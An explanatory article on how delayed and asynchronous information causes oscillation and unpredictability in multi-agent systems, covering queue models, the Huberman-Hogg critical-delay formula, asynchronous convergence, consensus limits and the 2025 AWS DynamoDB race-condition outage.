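# Emergent collective behaviour and loss of predictability in distributed multi-agent systems with delayed information

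## Agents that decide separately on old information

A distributed multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers that share something, such as machines, roads or a market, and act on it separately, without a central authority directing them. They learn about each other through reports, prices or messages, so the information they act on is partly out of date. Such groups can behave in ways that nobody designed into any member. They may swing back and forth between options, all choose the same one, fluctuate irregularly, or change abruptly after a long calm. Researchers have studied these effects since the late 1980s, at first in computer networks and later in queues, markets and groups of AI programs. Their main question is how far anyone can predict or steer such a group.

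### Two servers and an old report

One hundred programs use two identical servers, A and B, and each program gets its answers faster on the less busy one. A report shows how many programs were using each server four minutes ago. Every so often a program reads the report and moves to whichever server it shows as less busy.

Suppose 60 programs have been on A and 40 on B for some time when they start to use the report. If each program reconsiders about once every ten minutes, roughly five of A's users will do so each minute. For simplicity, assume exactly five programs a minute leave whichever server the report shows as busier. With an up-to-date report, the programs would split evenly after two minutes and stop switching. With a report four minutes old, they keep leaving A until minute six, when the report first shows the even split. By then A has 30 users and B has 70. Programs then move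 back to A, which reaches 50 users in minute ten and 70 in minute fourteen, when the report again shows an even split. From then on, the number of users on A swings between 30 and 70, with a full cycle every sixteen minutes. Cutting the delay to two minutes would halve the swing, to between 40 and 60.

All the programs in this example work correctly, and nothing in their code calls for the swings. The example does exaggerate, because its programs react to even the smallest difference. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, gave customers a gentler rule: when the reported queues are 5 and 6 people long, about 73% of newcomers join the shorter one, and when the queues look equal, half join each. In a related model, Doldo and Pender (2021), in *Queues with Updating Information*, multiply the queue lengths by an adjustable number before applying the rule. With a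 multiplier of 0.1, only about 52% join the shorter queue when the difference is one person. The multiplier is one way to express *response strength* (s), which is how sharply agents' preference for a resource falls as its reported use rises. When the response is gentle and the delay is short, the swings die out.

### The terms

An *agent* is anything that repeatedly chooses an action based on the information it has. It may be a program, a person, or an *LLM agent*, whose choices come from a large language model. A *distributed system* is a set of agents that communicate with each other, in which each agent acts only on the information that has reached it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) formalise this for computers by requiring that a processor's actions depend only on its local history, which consists of its initial information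 and the events it has observed since.

The *state* of a system is everything one needs to know now to work out what happens next. With a delay, the state of the two servers includes the numbers of users on A and B both now and over the last four minutes. Two groups of users may both be split 50 and 50 this minute and yet move in opposite directions, because one previously had 60 on A and the other had 40, and the agents have yet to act on those older figures. For the same reason, Pender and colleagues start their equations from a record of both queues over the whole preceding delay.

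Information about the system's state can be partial, uncertain or stale. *Partial* information leaves something out. For example, a report may give the number of users but not which of them are about to move. *Uncertain* information may be wrong. In *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, Youssefmir and Huberman model uncertainty by adding a random error to the true benefit of each resource, so two agents looking at the same moment can disagree about which is better. *Stale* information was correct when recorded but may no longer be. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Billard observes in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information* that even an agent with instantaneous information would not know what the others were going to choose, and one that also knew their strategies could still be unsure what reward the combined choices would bring.

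The *delay* (τ) is the time between the moment a piece of information was true and the moment an agent acts on it. Part of the delay usually comes from reporting. Pender and colleagues reproduce a Florida hospital's web page, marked 4:04 pm, that gave an emergency-room wait of 12 minutes as of 3:44. The agent can add further delay, as when a visitor to Disneyland reads a waiting time on a phone and then has to walk to the ride. Michael Mitzenmacher's *How useful is old information?* studies almost exactly the two-server problem, with tasks that choose a processor using the queue lengths from T seconds earlier. Mitzenmacher notes that the same model covers a task that takes time to reach its chosen processor.

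Agents also act at different times, with no common clock to set the order of their decisions. This is called *asynchronous updating*. Youssefmir and Huberman give each agent a *re-evaluation rate* (α). The chance that an agent reconsiders in a very short time Δt is αΔt, whatever the others are doing. At α = 0.1 per minute, an agent reconsiders once every ten minutes on average, but it may do so twice in one minute and then not for half an hour.

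### Three kinds of old report

"Delayed information" covers several arrangements that behave differently. With a *constant delay*, the report is always the same age. With a *report refreshed at intervals*, a new snapshot replaces the old one every Δ minutes. Its age at time t is t − ⌊t/Δ⌋Δ, where ⌊t/Δ⌋ is the number of complete intervals so far. The age rises from zero to Δ and then drops back to zero, forming a sawtooth when plotted against time. A *moving average* combines all the values from a recent window into one. Pender and colleagues report that hospitals commonly publish waiting times averaged over the past four hours.

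In this example, a queue is empty at noon and grows by one person a minute. The table shows what a newcomer would read a few minutes later.

| Time | True length | Constant delay of 4 minutes | Refreshed every 4 minutes | Average of the last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:08 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 12:09 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 12:10 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 12:11 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 12:12 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

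While a queue grows steadily, the average lags behind it by half the window, so a four-hour average is about two hours behind. The average also keeps rising for a while after the queue starts to shrink. The refreshed report is exactly right at each refresh, but everyone who arrives before the next one sees the same information. In Doldo and Pender's model, new arrivals therefore join the two queues in fixed proportions between refreshes, and once the system oscillates, the longer queue at one refresh is the shorter one at the next.

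The type of delay affects how to calculate when oscillations start and how large they become. Pender and colleagues found that, under a constant delay, the delay at which two queues begin to oscillate falls steadily as the arrival rate rises. With a moving average, the length of the averaging window at which oscillation begins has no such simple relation to the arrival rate. Doldo and Pender needed a new method to find the size of the oscillations under periodic refreshing, because the standard approximation for constant delays fails when the age of the information keeps changing.

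### Feedback, fixed points and cycles

Fewer agents choose either of the two servers as it gets busier, so a departure from the even split causes a movement in the opposite direction. This is *negative feedback*. In *positive feedback*, a popular resource attracts more users. For example, a server that already holds the data most agents ask for may answer the next agent faster than an idle one would, in which case a lead of 60 to 40 tends to grow.

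The benefit of using a resource can rise as more agents use it and then fall as it becomes crowded. In an example of Youssefmir and Huberman's, the benefit of using resource 1 is 4 + 7f − 5.333f², where f is the fraction of agents using it. This rises from 4 to about 6.3 as f approaches two-thirds, then falls to about 5.7 when every agent uses it. The benefit of using resource 2 only falls with use, and equals 7 minus three times the fraction of agents using it.

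A *fixed point* is a state of the whole system that does not change. Individual agents may still move, as long as arrivals balance departures. In this example, agents with exact and current information have no reason to move when both resources give the same payoff, which happens at two values of f. At f = 3/4 both payoffs are 6.25. If a few extra agents move to resource 1, its payoff falls below that of resource 2 and they move back. At f = 0 both payoffs are 4, but as soon as a few agents try resource 1, its payoff rises above that of resource 2 and others follow, so the system does not return to f = 0.

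Delay does not move a fixed point. If nothing has changed for longer than the delay, the old report is still correct, and agents who rely on it choose as they would with a fresh one. An even split between the two servers is therefore a fixed point whether the report is four seconds or four hours old. Delay does affect whether the group ever settles there. In the opening example, the alternative to settling is a *cycle*, in which the system repeatedly passes through the same series of states. Systems can also move irregularly without ever repeating, and chaos is one example.

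### Why the delay cannot simply go

Signals take time to travel, and machines take time to measure, send and process them. Billard notes that more frequent messages reduce the age of information, but only down to the network's minimum latency. Every message also uses computing resources, so operators choose part of the delay themselves. Doldo and Pender give the cost of information and computing as one reason managers refresh their reports periodically.

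Agreeing on a plan could help agents work around stale reports, but guaranteed agreement is hard to reach. Halpern and Moses call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Their main illustration is an older puzzle about two generals who will win only if they attack together, and whose messengers may be captured. General A sends "attack at dawn". A cannot count on B to attack until B's reply arrives, B cannot count on A without knowing that the reply arrived, and each further message adds at most one level of knowledge. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan worked with k + 1 messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver must attack whether it arrives or not. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work with k. Repeating this step reduces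 the number to zero, but with no messages neither general attacks. Halpern and Moses prove the general result that when messages may fail to arrive, or may take unlimited time, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without it.

Halpern and Moses's original argument attributes the failure to uncertainty about delivery, whereas Billard attributes it to the age of the information. If every message took exactly one second, and everyone knew this, a message's content would become common knowledge one second after sending. A shared clock would also work if messages carried the time and arrived within a known limit. Real networks always have a little uncertainty about delivery, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, such networks never reach common knowledge of anything new. This is less restrictive in practice than it seems,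 because the generals can still follow a plan under which both attack with high probability. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) changes the definition to concern what each party knows at its own moment, the sender on sending and the receiver on receiving. A note sent by carrier pigeon can then become common knowledge even if the flight takes between seven and eight hours, provided the pigeon is certain to arrive. This repairs the concept for many practical purposes, but it does not help the two servers, because a queue length sent by pigeon is still at least seven hours old when it arrives.

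### From computational ecologies to language models

The study of such systems took shape at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California, where Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg worked on what they called *computational ecologies*. *The Ecology of Computation* (Huberman, 1988) collected articles that applied ecology, game theory, market mechanisms and evolutionary biology to networks of computers. Huberman also explained the idea to a wider readership in a magazine article of the same name. In a closed system, a central scheduler with information about the whole system sets when each program runs. In the open networks then spreading through offices and laboratories, programs moved between workstations, printers and servers as needed and made local decisions on imperfect and sometimes delayed information, much like the members of a biological community. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets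 and Computation*, in the 1988 volume, added that the software in an open system may serve owners with different goals, and proposed organising it through markets.

Huberman and Hogg turned the biological comparison into a theory, with an equation for the fraction of agents using each resource when their information is imperfect and old. According to Billard's summary, the equation allows a population to settle down, oscillate temporarily or indefinitely, or behave chaotically. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that even agents built to serve a single overall goal, with no conflict between owners, can fail to sustain cooperation because each has limited knowledge.

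The question returned when developers began to build agents on large language models. In the Xerox models, researchers wrote the rules that agents followed, including how strongly they responded. An LLM agent reads a description of its situation and makes a choice, so researchers have to measure how sharply it reacts to a busy server. Many LLM agents also run on copies of the same few models, so a hundred of them reading one report may vary much less in their choices than a hundred people would. By 2026 researchers were running experiments on populations of LLM agents.

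## Asynchronous updating: when the order of events changes the outcome

Asynchrony and delay can occur separately. Committee members who vote one after another by a show of hands act at different times, but each sees how the earlier ones voted. Shops that all reset their prices on the first of the month, using last month's sales, act at the same time on old information. The hundred programs sharing two servers had both problems. Faster reports would have reduced the delay but would not have determined which program acted first.

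### One rule, several orders

Two agents, X and Y, both start on resource 1, and resource 2 is empty. Each agent switches resources whenever the other is on the same one. Both have exact, current information. If they act at the same moment, they both move to resource 2, then both move back, and continue this way forever, always sharing a resource. If they take turns, starting with X, then X moves to resource 2, Y is alone on resource 1, and neither moves again.

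Now suppose the agents take turns, but each sees where the other was before the previous turn. X moves to resource 2. Y still sees X on resource 1, so it moves there too. If the agents strictly alternate, they repeat a cycle of six turns and are on the same resource after four of them. If a coin toss decides who acts next, they settle once an agent that has just moved away from the other also gets the next turn. That agent stays where it is, and by the following turn the delayed information matches the agents' actual positions, so neither moves again.

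Different asynchronous update orders can lead to different results. *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (2016) cites a study by Cornforth and colleagues of one-dimensional cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. The study found that the type of asynchronous order dramatically affected the automata's long-run behaviour.

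Simultaneous moves can also help a group. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010) describes a version where players can treat each opponent differently. If half the choices are cooperative at the start, cooperation eventually takes over when everyone updates together, but falls to the initial level of mutual cooperation when players update one at a time. Two players who defect against each other can both switch to cooperation in a single step only if they move together.

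### A pattern that needed a clock

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Each player played against its neighbours and itself, then copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Two cooperators scored 1 each, a defector scored T (between 1 and 2) against a cooperator, and all other scores were roughly zero. All players updated at once. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely in shifting patterns, and for some values of T the share of cooperators reached the same level from any starting arrangement. Other researchers took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

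In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that social life seldom has a global clock. They reran Nowak and May's model on a 99 by 99 grid, with one defector in the centre and cooperators everywhere else. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, which was still there after 217 generations. They then let at most one player update in each very short time step, and chose the step's length so that an average player still updated once per generation. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. The same happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

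If T is 1.9 and each player has eight neighbours, the lone defector earns 8 × 1.9 = 15.2, while each neighbouring cooperator earns 8. If all players update at once, all eight neighbours switch and form a solid block of nine defectors. If they update one at a time, a single neighbour switches first. This lowers the original defector's score to 13.3 and also lowers the scores of nearby cooperators, so the next player to update compares different scores and the block no longer grows symmetrically.

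Huberman and Glance added delayed scores to the asynchronous version to test whether simultaneous updating, in which everyone acts on the previous generation's scores, could serve as a rough way to represent delay. Longer delays produced more cooperation in the long run, and very long ones also made the system slower to settle. Delay thus restored some of the cooperation lost when updating became asynchronous, but they warned that an asynchronous system with delays need not behave like the synchronous one.

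Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994, arguing that spatial structure benefits cooperation in a variety of settings. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, ran a much broader test, simulating 10,000 players in 1,681 different two-player games, with 100 runs per game, four rules for copying neighbours, and both synchronous and asynchronous updating. They found that asynchrony affected the outcome only in exceptional cases. Under Nowak and May's copy-the-best rule, the one important difference appeared in a small group of *snowdrift games*, in which cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Huberman and Glance's game is in this group, at the border with the prisoner's dilemma.

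The results also weakened Nowak and May's broader claim, because under the other three copying rules the grid gave cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost no benefit, even with simultaneous updating. Huberman and Glance were right about the particular pattern, but order matters less often than their example suggests. Copy-the-best is an all-or-nothing rule, so a tiny difference in scores can reverse a player's choice. When players copy with a probability that depends on scores, changing the order usually has less effect on the average outcome, although Roca and colleagues still found some differences under one of the probabilistic rules.

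It is also not always clear which order is realistic. Huberman and Glance accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction, and *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) examines an intermediate case, in which a fixed fraction of players updates at each step. A practical precaution is to run a simulation under several orders. Kehoe (2017), in *Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies*, did this with Sugarscape, a well-known simulated society, to check that its results did not depend on the updating method.

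### When old values do no lasting harm

Some systems reach the same result under every reasonable order of updates. *Parallel and distributed iterative algorithms* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) surveys computations in which many processors each update one part of a shared answer. Each processor works at its own pace with whatever values it has received, and messages may arrive late or out of order.

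Let xᵢ be the number that agent i controls, and fᵢ(x) the new value that agent i would calculate from the full list of numbers x. Let x* be a fixed point, so that fᵢ(x*) = xᵢ* for every agent. The *asynchronous convergence theorem* guarantees that the numbers approach x* if, for some constant a below 1,

maxᵢ |fᵢ(x) − xᵢ*| ≤ a · maxᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|.

This condition is a *max-norm contraction*. It measures the system's error by its largest single error, and requires that this error would shrink by at least the factor a if all agents recalculated from the same list. The full version allows a different weight for each agent's error. The theorem's only timing requirements are that no agent ever stops updating and that every old value eventually drops out of use, so the delay has no upper limit.

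Two programs share a network link. Program X sets its sending rate to x = 6 − y/2, where y is the last rate it received from Y. Program Y sets its rate to y = 6 − x/2, where x is the last rate it received from X. The fixed point is x = y = 4. An error of 2 in the reported rate causes an error of 1 in the new rate, so a = 1/2.

Both programs start at 0, which is 4 below the fixed point. X calculates 6, and will keep calculating 6 until it receives a new value from Y. Y, also using the old value 0, gets 6 as well. Both rates are now within 2 of the fixed point. A late message containing y = 0 can only make X calculate 6 again. Once the initial zeros are out of use, every rate the programs use lies between 2 and 6, so every new rate lies between 3 and 5. When the older values are also out of use, the range narrows to between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on towards 4. The order of updates affects how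 long each stage takes, but not the final rates.

Bertsekas's general proof, published in 1983, follows the same steps with a series of nested boxes. A box has a separate range for each agent's number. Separate ranges matter because an agent may combine a value from noon with another from early morning, even if the two never existed at the same moment. If each value lies within its own range, the combination lies within the box, and the result of the next calculation lies within a smaller box.

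Delay slows convergence. Feyzmahdavian and Johansson (2021), in *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization*, consider an error that would shrink by a factor of a at each step with fresh information. If the information is at most τ steps old, they guarantee a factor of a^(1/(1+τ)) per step. With a = 1/2 and τ = 9, the error bound halves every ten steps rather than every step. Their results also cover delays that keep growing, for example to a fifth of the number of steps so far, because each old value eventually drops out of use.

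Waiting for every agent before each update can be slower than updating asynchronously. Suppose messages take three time units and a calculation takes one. A synchronised system then completes one round every four units, so if each round halves the error (a = 1/2), the error halves every four units. A formula from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gives a halving every unit for agents that don't wait, if each agent's next error depends mainly on its own current error and others' errors carry over at no more than 5%. They also point out that an asynchronous computation of a traffic equilibrium can serve as a model of the traffic itself, in which each driver adjusts their route to current conditions.

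Another of their examples shows why the contraction condition is essential. Three programs each hold a number. At every update, a program takes 1.5 times its own number, adds the other two numbers, and subtracts a small fraction of the total from its own number. With fresh information, all three numbers approach zero. But if all three start at 3 and each program updates many times before receiving new values from the others, each number settles where 1.5x + 3 + 3 = 0, which is −4. After they exchange results and repeat the process, each number reaches 5.33, then −7.11, and the error keeps growing by a third per round. If the programs multiplied their own numbers by 3 instead of 1.5, the sequence would shrink towards zero, starting 3, −2, 1.33. Some computations of this kind converge only while the age of the information stays below a limit, which is one form of critical delay.

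A contraction also has only one fixed point. The system of two agents choosing between resources has two, because either agent may end up on resource 1. On Nowak and May's grid, all cooperating and all defecting are both fixed points. The theorem does not cover these cases, and the order of events can determine the outcome in them. Engineers can use the theorem directly where a contraction exists. *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure* (2026) relies on a version that requires a contraction and a finite limit on the delay.

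### Choosing one answer together

The two programs' equations determine their sending rates in advance. But agents often have to choose between equally good answers, such as which of two servers will hold the master copy of a file, and the choice is useful only if they all agree. They also need to know when they have agreed. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that an asynchronous computation may already have reached its answer without any processor detecting it.

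In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a limit on such decisions. Their theorem covers processes that follow fixed rules without random choices, with no upper limit on how long a step or a message may take. Every message to a working process eventually arrives, unlike the messages in the two generals problem, which may be lost. But one process may stop for good at any moment, and the others cannot tell a stopped process from a very slow one. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee both that the working processes never disagree and that they always reach a decision.

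The proof begins with a case in which timing decides the result. Suppose three processes vote 0 or 1, and a unanimous vote must win. Changing one vote at a time leads from 000 to 001, 011 and 111. If the votes alone always fixed the result, changing one process's vote somewhere along this path would change the result from 0 to 1. But that process might have stopped before sending anything. The other two would then see the same messages in both cases and would have to decide the same way. So for at least one set of votes, the result is still open at the start. The second part of the proof shows that from any open situation, some order of events leads to another open situation while still delivering every message eventually. The processes can therefore continue for ever without deciding.

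The theorem rules out a guarantee that processes will decide, but in practice they usually do. Leslie Lamport's Paxos procedure never allows two different decisions. It can stall while messages are slow, but it finishes once enough processes communicate promptly for long enough. Procedures that make random choices can reduce the probability of remaining undecided towards zero. If the designers know a reliable upper limit on delays, a process that takes longer to respond must have stopped, and the others can safely continue without it.

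### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service, AWS, disrupted customers for more than fourteen hours. It began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to a *race condition*, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

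Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly produces plans that specify which addresses to list. Three other programs, called Enactors, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that a failure in one does not stop the others. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in force. It then applies the plan to each endpoint in turn. Endpoints are the names at which programs contact the service.

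The table shows the sequence that caused the outage, with invented plan numbers.

| Step | First Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 and starts work | Has not started | 9 |
| 2 | Meets unusual delays and keeps retrying | Applies plan 50 to all endpoints | 50 |
| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 10 | Starts a clean-up of very old plans | 10 |
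| 4 | Has finished with this endpoint | Deletes plan 10 | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address for the main endpoint. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The design relied on each Enactor finishing before the result of its check went out of date. Enactors usually did, but this time the result was correct when the check was made and out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. A check made in the same indivisible operation as the write would have rejected plan 10. The clean-up relied on a related assumption, that a plan many generations old could no longer be in use.

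Either mistake might have been minor without the other. If the old plan had only replaced the newer one, the next update would probably have corrected the error, much as the two sending programs recover from a late message. The deletion made that correction impossible. The convergence theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that later updates can still make progress after any update, however old the information that update used.

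DynamoDB failed at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am, but some customers had to wait until 2:40 am for their cached copies of the empty record to expire. Customers with replicas of their tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged.

Other services took much longer to recover. Amazon's system for starting new virtual machines keeps temporary leases on its physical servers, and these had been expiring during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that renewals timed out before finishing, which created more work. The overload continued after DynamoDB was working again, until engineers limited incoming requests and restarted machines. By 5:28 am all the leases were back, but a backlog of network settings remained. New machines went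 into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, and the load balancers repeatedly removed working machines and put them back. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 am. The main disruption ended at 2:20 pm, though a few database clusters remained unavailable until the following morning.

Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said that, before turning them back on, it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to test recovery of the lease system, and to restrict new work based on queue length. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage led customers to discuss backup systems, spreading services across several regions, and leaving public clouds altogether.

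### Language models that read and act at once

Most LLM agents work in turns. They read, think, act and then read the result, and the situation may change while they think. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several processes of the same model run at once and read each other's output as it is generated. For example, one process can reason about a problem while another summarises the reasoning for the user. They used the openly available Qwen 3.x models, without special training, to run agents that watched live video, played video games and monitored computer systems.

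Here the ordering problem arises within a single agent. When several processes write while reading each other's unfinished work, the resulting memory may differ from any the model could have produced by processing the same text in sequence. Yakushev and colleagues found that the models could still make sense of it. For a report that several processes write together, they suggest a lock that makes each process wait its turn, so that the contributions do not become garbled.

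## How delay turns a stable system into an oscillating one

Agents that respond gently can settle if their information is recent enough, unlike the hundred programs in the opening example. In the late 1980s Huberman and Hogg wrote an equation for such agents, and a short calculation from it gives how recent the information must be.

### The Huberman-Hogg equation

Suppose a large population shares two resources, and let f be the fraction of agents using resource 1. Each agent reconsiders at rate α, so in a short time Δt a fraction αΔt of the population makes a new choice. Agents who were on resource 1 make up αfΔt of the population. If each agent that reconsiders picks resource 1 with probability ρ, a fraction αρΔt ends up there. The change in f is the second amount minus the first, and dividing by Δt gives

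df/dt = α(ρ − f).

For example, suppose 60% of agents use resource 1, 80% of those reconsidering prefer it, and agents reconsider once every ten minutes on average. Then f, the fraction of agents using resource 1, rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.02 per minute, or two percentage points per minute.

The probability ρ depends on the payoffs of the two resources, G₁ and G₂. In the version that Youssefmir and Huberman set out, agents see each payoff with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and pick whichever resource looks better. This gives

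ρ = ½ [1 + erf((G₁ − G₂) / 2σ)],

where erf, the error function, is a standard S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. When the payoffs are equal, half the agents choose each resource. When resource 1 pays σ more than resource 2, 76% choose it, and when it pays 3σ more, 98% do.

The payoffs depend on how many agents use each resource, so ρ is a function of f. If agents see the payoffs as they were a time τ ago, the equation becomes

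df/dt = α(ρ(f(t−τ)) − f(t)).

Only the first term contains the delay. Agents choose where to go using old information, but only agents now at resource 1 can leave it. The second term steadies the system because a crowded resource loses more agents per minute, even if the agents' information is wrong. At a fixed point f\*, the two terms balance, so ρ(f\*) = f\*.

### Finding the critical delay

Let u = f − f\* be a small departure from the fixed point. Close to f\*, the graph of ρ is almost a straight line. If agents avoid busy resources, the line slopes downwards, and its steepness is the response strength, s = −ρ′(f\*). With s = 2, a report showing one percentage point too many agents on resource 1 lowers the chance of choosing it by two points. Replacing ρ by this line gives

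du/dt = −αu(t) − αs·u(t−τ).

Without delay, the right-hand side is −α(1 + s)u, so the departure dies away exponentially, and a stronger response only makes it die away faster. With a long delay, agents go on correcting a departure that has already ended, and push f past the fixed point to the other side. At some delay in between, the swings should neither fade nor grow. To find it, try the steady swing u = cos ωt, where ω sets the speed of the oscillation:

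−ω sin ωt = −α cos ωt − αs cos(ωt − ωτ).

The last cosine equals cos ωt cos ωτ + sin ωt sin ωτ. The two sides must agree at every moment, so the terms in cos ωt must balance each other, and so must those in sin ωt. This gives two conditions:

cos ωτ = −1/s and sin ωτ = ω/(αs).

The squares of a sine and a cosine of the same angle add up to 1, so ω = α√(s² − 1). The first condition then gives the critical delay:

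τ_c = arccos(−1/s) / (α√(s² − 1)).

Small departures fade below this delay, but above it they grow until the straight line no longer approximates ρ well. Because f must stay between 0 and 1, the growth has to stop, and just above the critical delay the system typically settles into a regular cycle. This change from a stable fixed point to a cycle is a *Hopf bifurcation*. At much longer delays the motion can become chaotic.

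When s is below 1, the first condition has no solution, because a cosine is never less than −1. No delay, however long, can start a lasting oscillation. This is another form of the contraction condition from asynchronous computing. If every report over the last τ minutes was within 0.1 of the fixed point, the agents' new preferences are within 0.1 × s of it, and f moves into that narrower range.

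The critical delay is inversely proportional to α, so agents who reconsider twice as often can tolerate only half the delay. At the threshold, the angle ωτ lies between a quarter and a half of a full turn, so each cycle lasts two to four times the delay.

The formula applies when all agents have the same delay. Youssefmir and Huberman give the condition for a mixture of delays, and *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), by Hogg and Huberman, includes stability limits for agents who switch strategies.

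### A worked example

Youssefmir and Huberman's payoffs, introduced earlier, are 4 + 7f − 5.333f² for resource 1 and 7 − 3(1 − f) = 4 + 3f for resource 2. With exact information, the agents would settle at f = 0.75, which also gives the highest average payoff.

Youssefmir and Huberman set σ = 0.25 and α = 1, so one unit of time is the average interval between an agent's decisions. At f = 0.70, the payoff is 6.29 for resource 1 and 6.10 for resource 2. The difference of 0.19 gives ρ = ½[1 + erf(0.37)] = 0.70, so the fixed point is at about f = 0.70. More agents would prefer resource 1 if they saw the payoffs exactly, but some choose resource 2 by mistake.

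The response strength comes from the chain rule. As f increases, the payoff difference changes at a rate of 4 − 10.667f, which is −3.47 at the fixed point. For each unit of payoff difference, ρ changes at a rate of 0.98 there. Multiplying the two gives s = 3.41, and the critical delay is

τ_c = arccos(−1/3.41) / √(3.41² − 1) = 1.87 / 3.26 = 0.57.

Agents who reconsider every ten minutes on average would therefore start to oscillate once their information was more than 5.7 minutes old. At a delay of 0.5 units, each swing is about a quarter smaller than the one before. At 0.65, small swings initially grow by about a quarter per cycle. In one of Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, the agents' delays ranged from 5 to 45 units, so even the shortest was almost nine times the critical value for agents with a single strategy.

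Greater uncertainty makes ρ less steep. The table shows the effect of changing σ and leaving the payoffs alone.

| Uncertainty σ | Fixed point f\* | Average payoff at f\* | Response strength s | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 6.25 | 8.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 6.23 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 6.20 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 6.13 | 0.7 | None |

When σ exceeds about 0.75, s falls below 1 and the fixed point is stable at every delay. Uncertainty also moves the fixed point away from the best division and towards equal use of both resources. In this example, the average payoff at σ = 1 is only 2% below its maximum, but the average payoff would fall to 5.83 if agents were so uncertain that they chose almost at random. Better information about payoffs therefore moves the fixed point closer to the best division, but makes it harder to keep stable when the information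 is old.

### The same threshold in queues

Pender and colleagues started from a different situation and arrived at the same formula. In their model, customers arrive at a total rate λ, choose between two queues using lengths from a time τ ago, and leave at rate μ each. The model has no limit on the number of servers, so service starts at once and a queue's length is simply the number of people present. Near the even split, the difference v between the two lengths obeys

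dv/dt = −μv(t) − (λ/2)·v(t−τ).

This is the equation for u again, with μ in place of α and λ/2μ in place of s. Customers in this model finish and leave rather than reconsider, and their departure steadies the system as reconsidering does in the Huberman-Hogg model.

With ten arrivals per unit of time and a service rate of 1, s is 5 and the critical delay is 0.36. If service took an hour on average, the critical delay would be about 22 minutes. Pender and colleagues solved the full equations numerically for these values and found that the queues settled at a delay of 0.34 and kept oscillating at 0.40. Pender and colleagues also proved that once the delay has made the even split unstable, increasing it further cannot make the split stable again.

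The response strength, s, in this example equals the average number of people in each queue, so busier systems start to oscillate at shorter delays. If the arrival rate doubles to 20, the critical delay falls to 0.17. The threshold also depends on how sensitive customers are to queue length. With the multiplier of 0.1 from the gentler rule described earlier, s would be only 0.5, and no constant delay would make the queues oscillate. In *Queues with Delayed Information*, Doldo and Pender (2022) extended the result to any number of queues and any rule that makes longer queues less attractive. The rule affects the threshold only through the proportional rate at which a queue's attractiveness falls with each extra person, measured at the fixed point. Multiplying that rate by the average queue length gives s. How customers would react to an empty queue or an enormous one can affect the size of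 the swings but doesn't change the threshold.

### Averages and variable delays

A constant delay can cause oscillation at a shorter lag than a moving average does. When Pender and colleagues gave customers a moving average instead, with the same arrival and service rates, the queues still settled with an averaging window of 2 but oscillated with a window of 4. Their equation for the threshold has to be solved numerically, and it puts the start of oscillation at a window of about 2.1. A moving average lags by half its window, so the lag at this threshold is just over 1, about three times the constant delay that the same queues can tolerate.

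For these rates, the equation has a second solution at about 6.0, and the queues settle again when the window is longer than this. Such a window covers most of a full swing, so the highs and lows largely cancel out and customers see little to react to. The equation also implies that a window can cause oscillation only if s is above about 4.6, compared with 1 for a constant delay. With s = 5, the example is only just in the range where averaging can fail to prevent oscillation.

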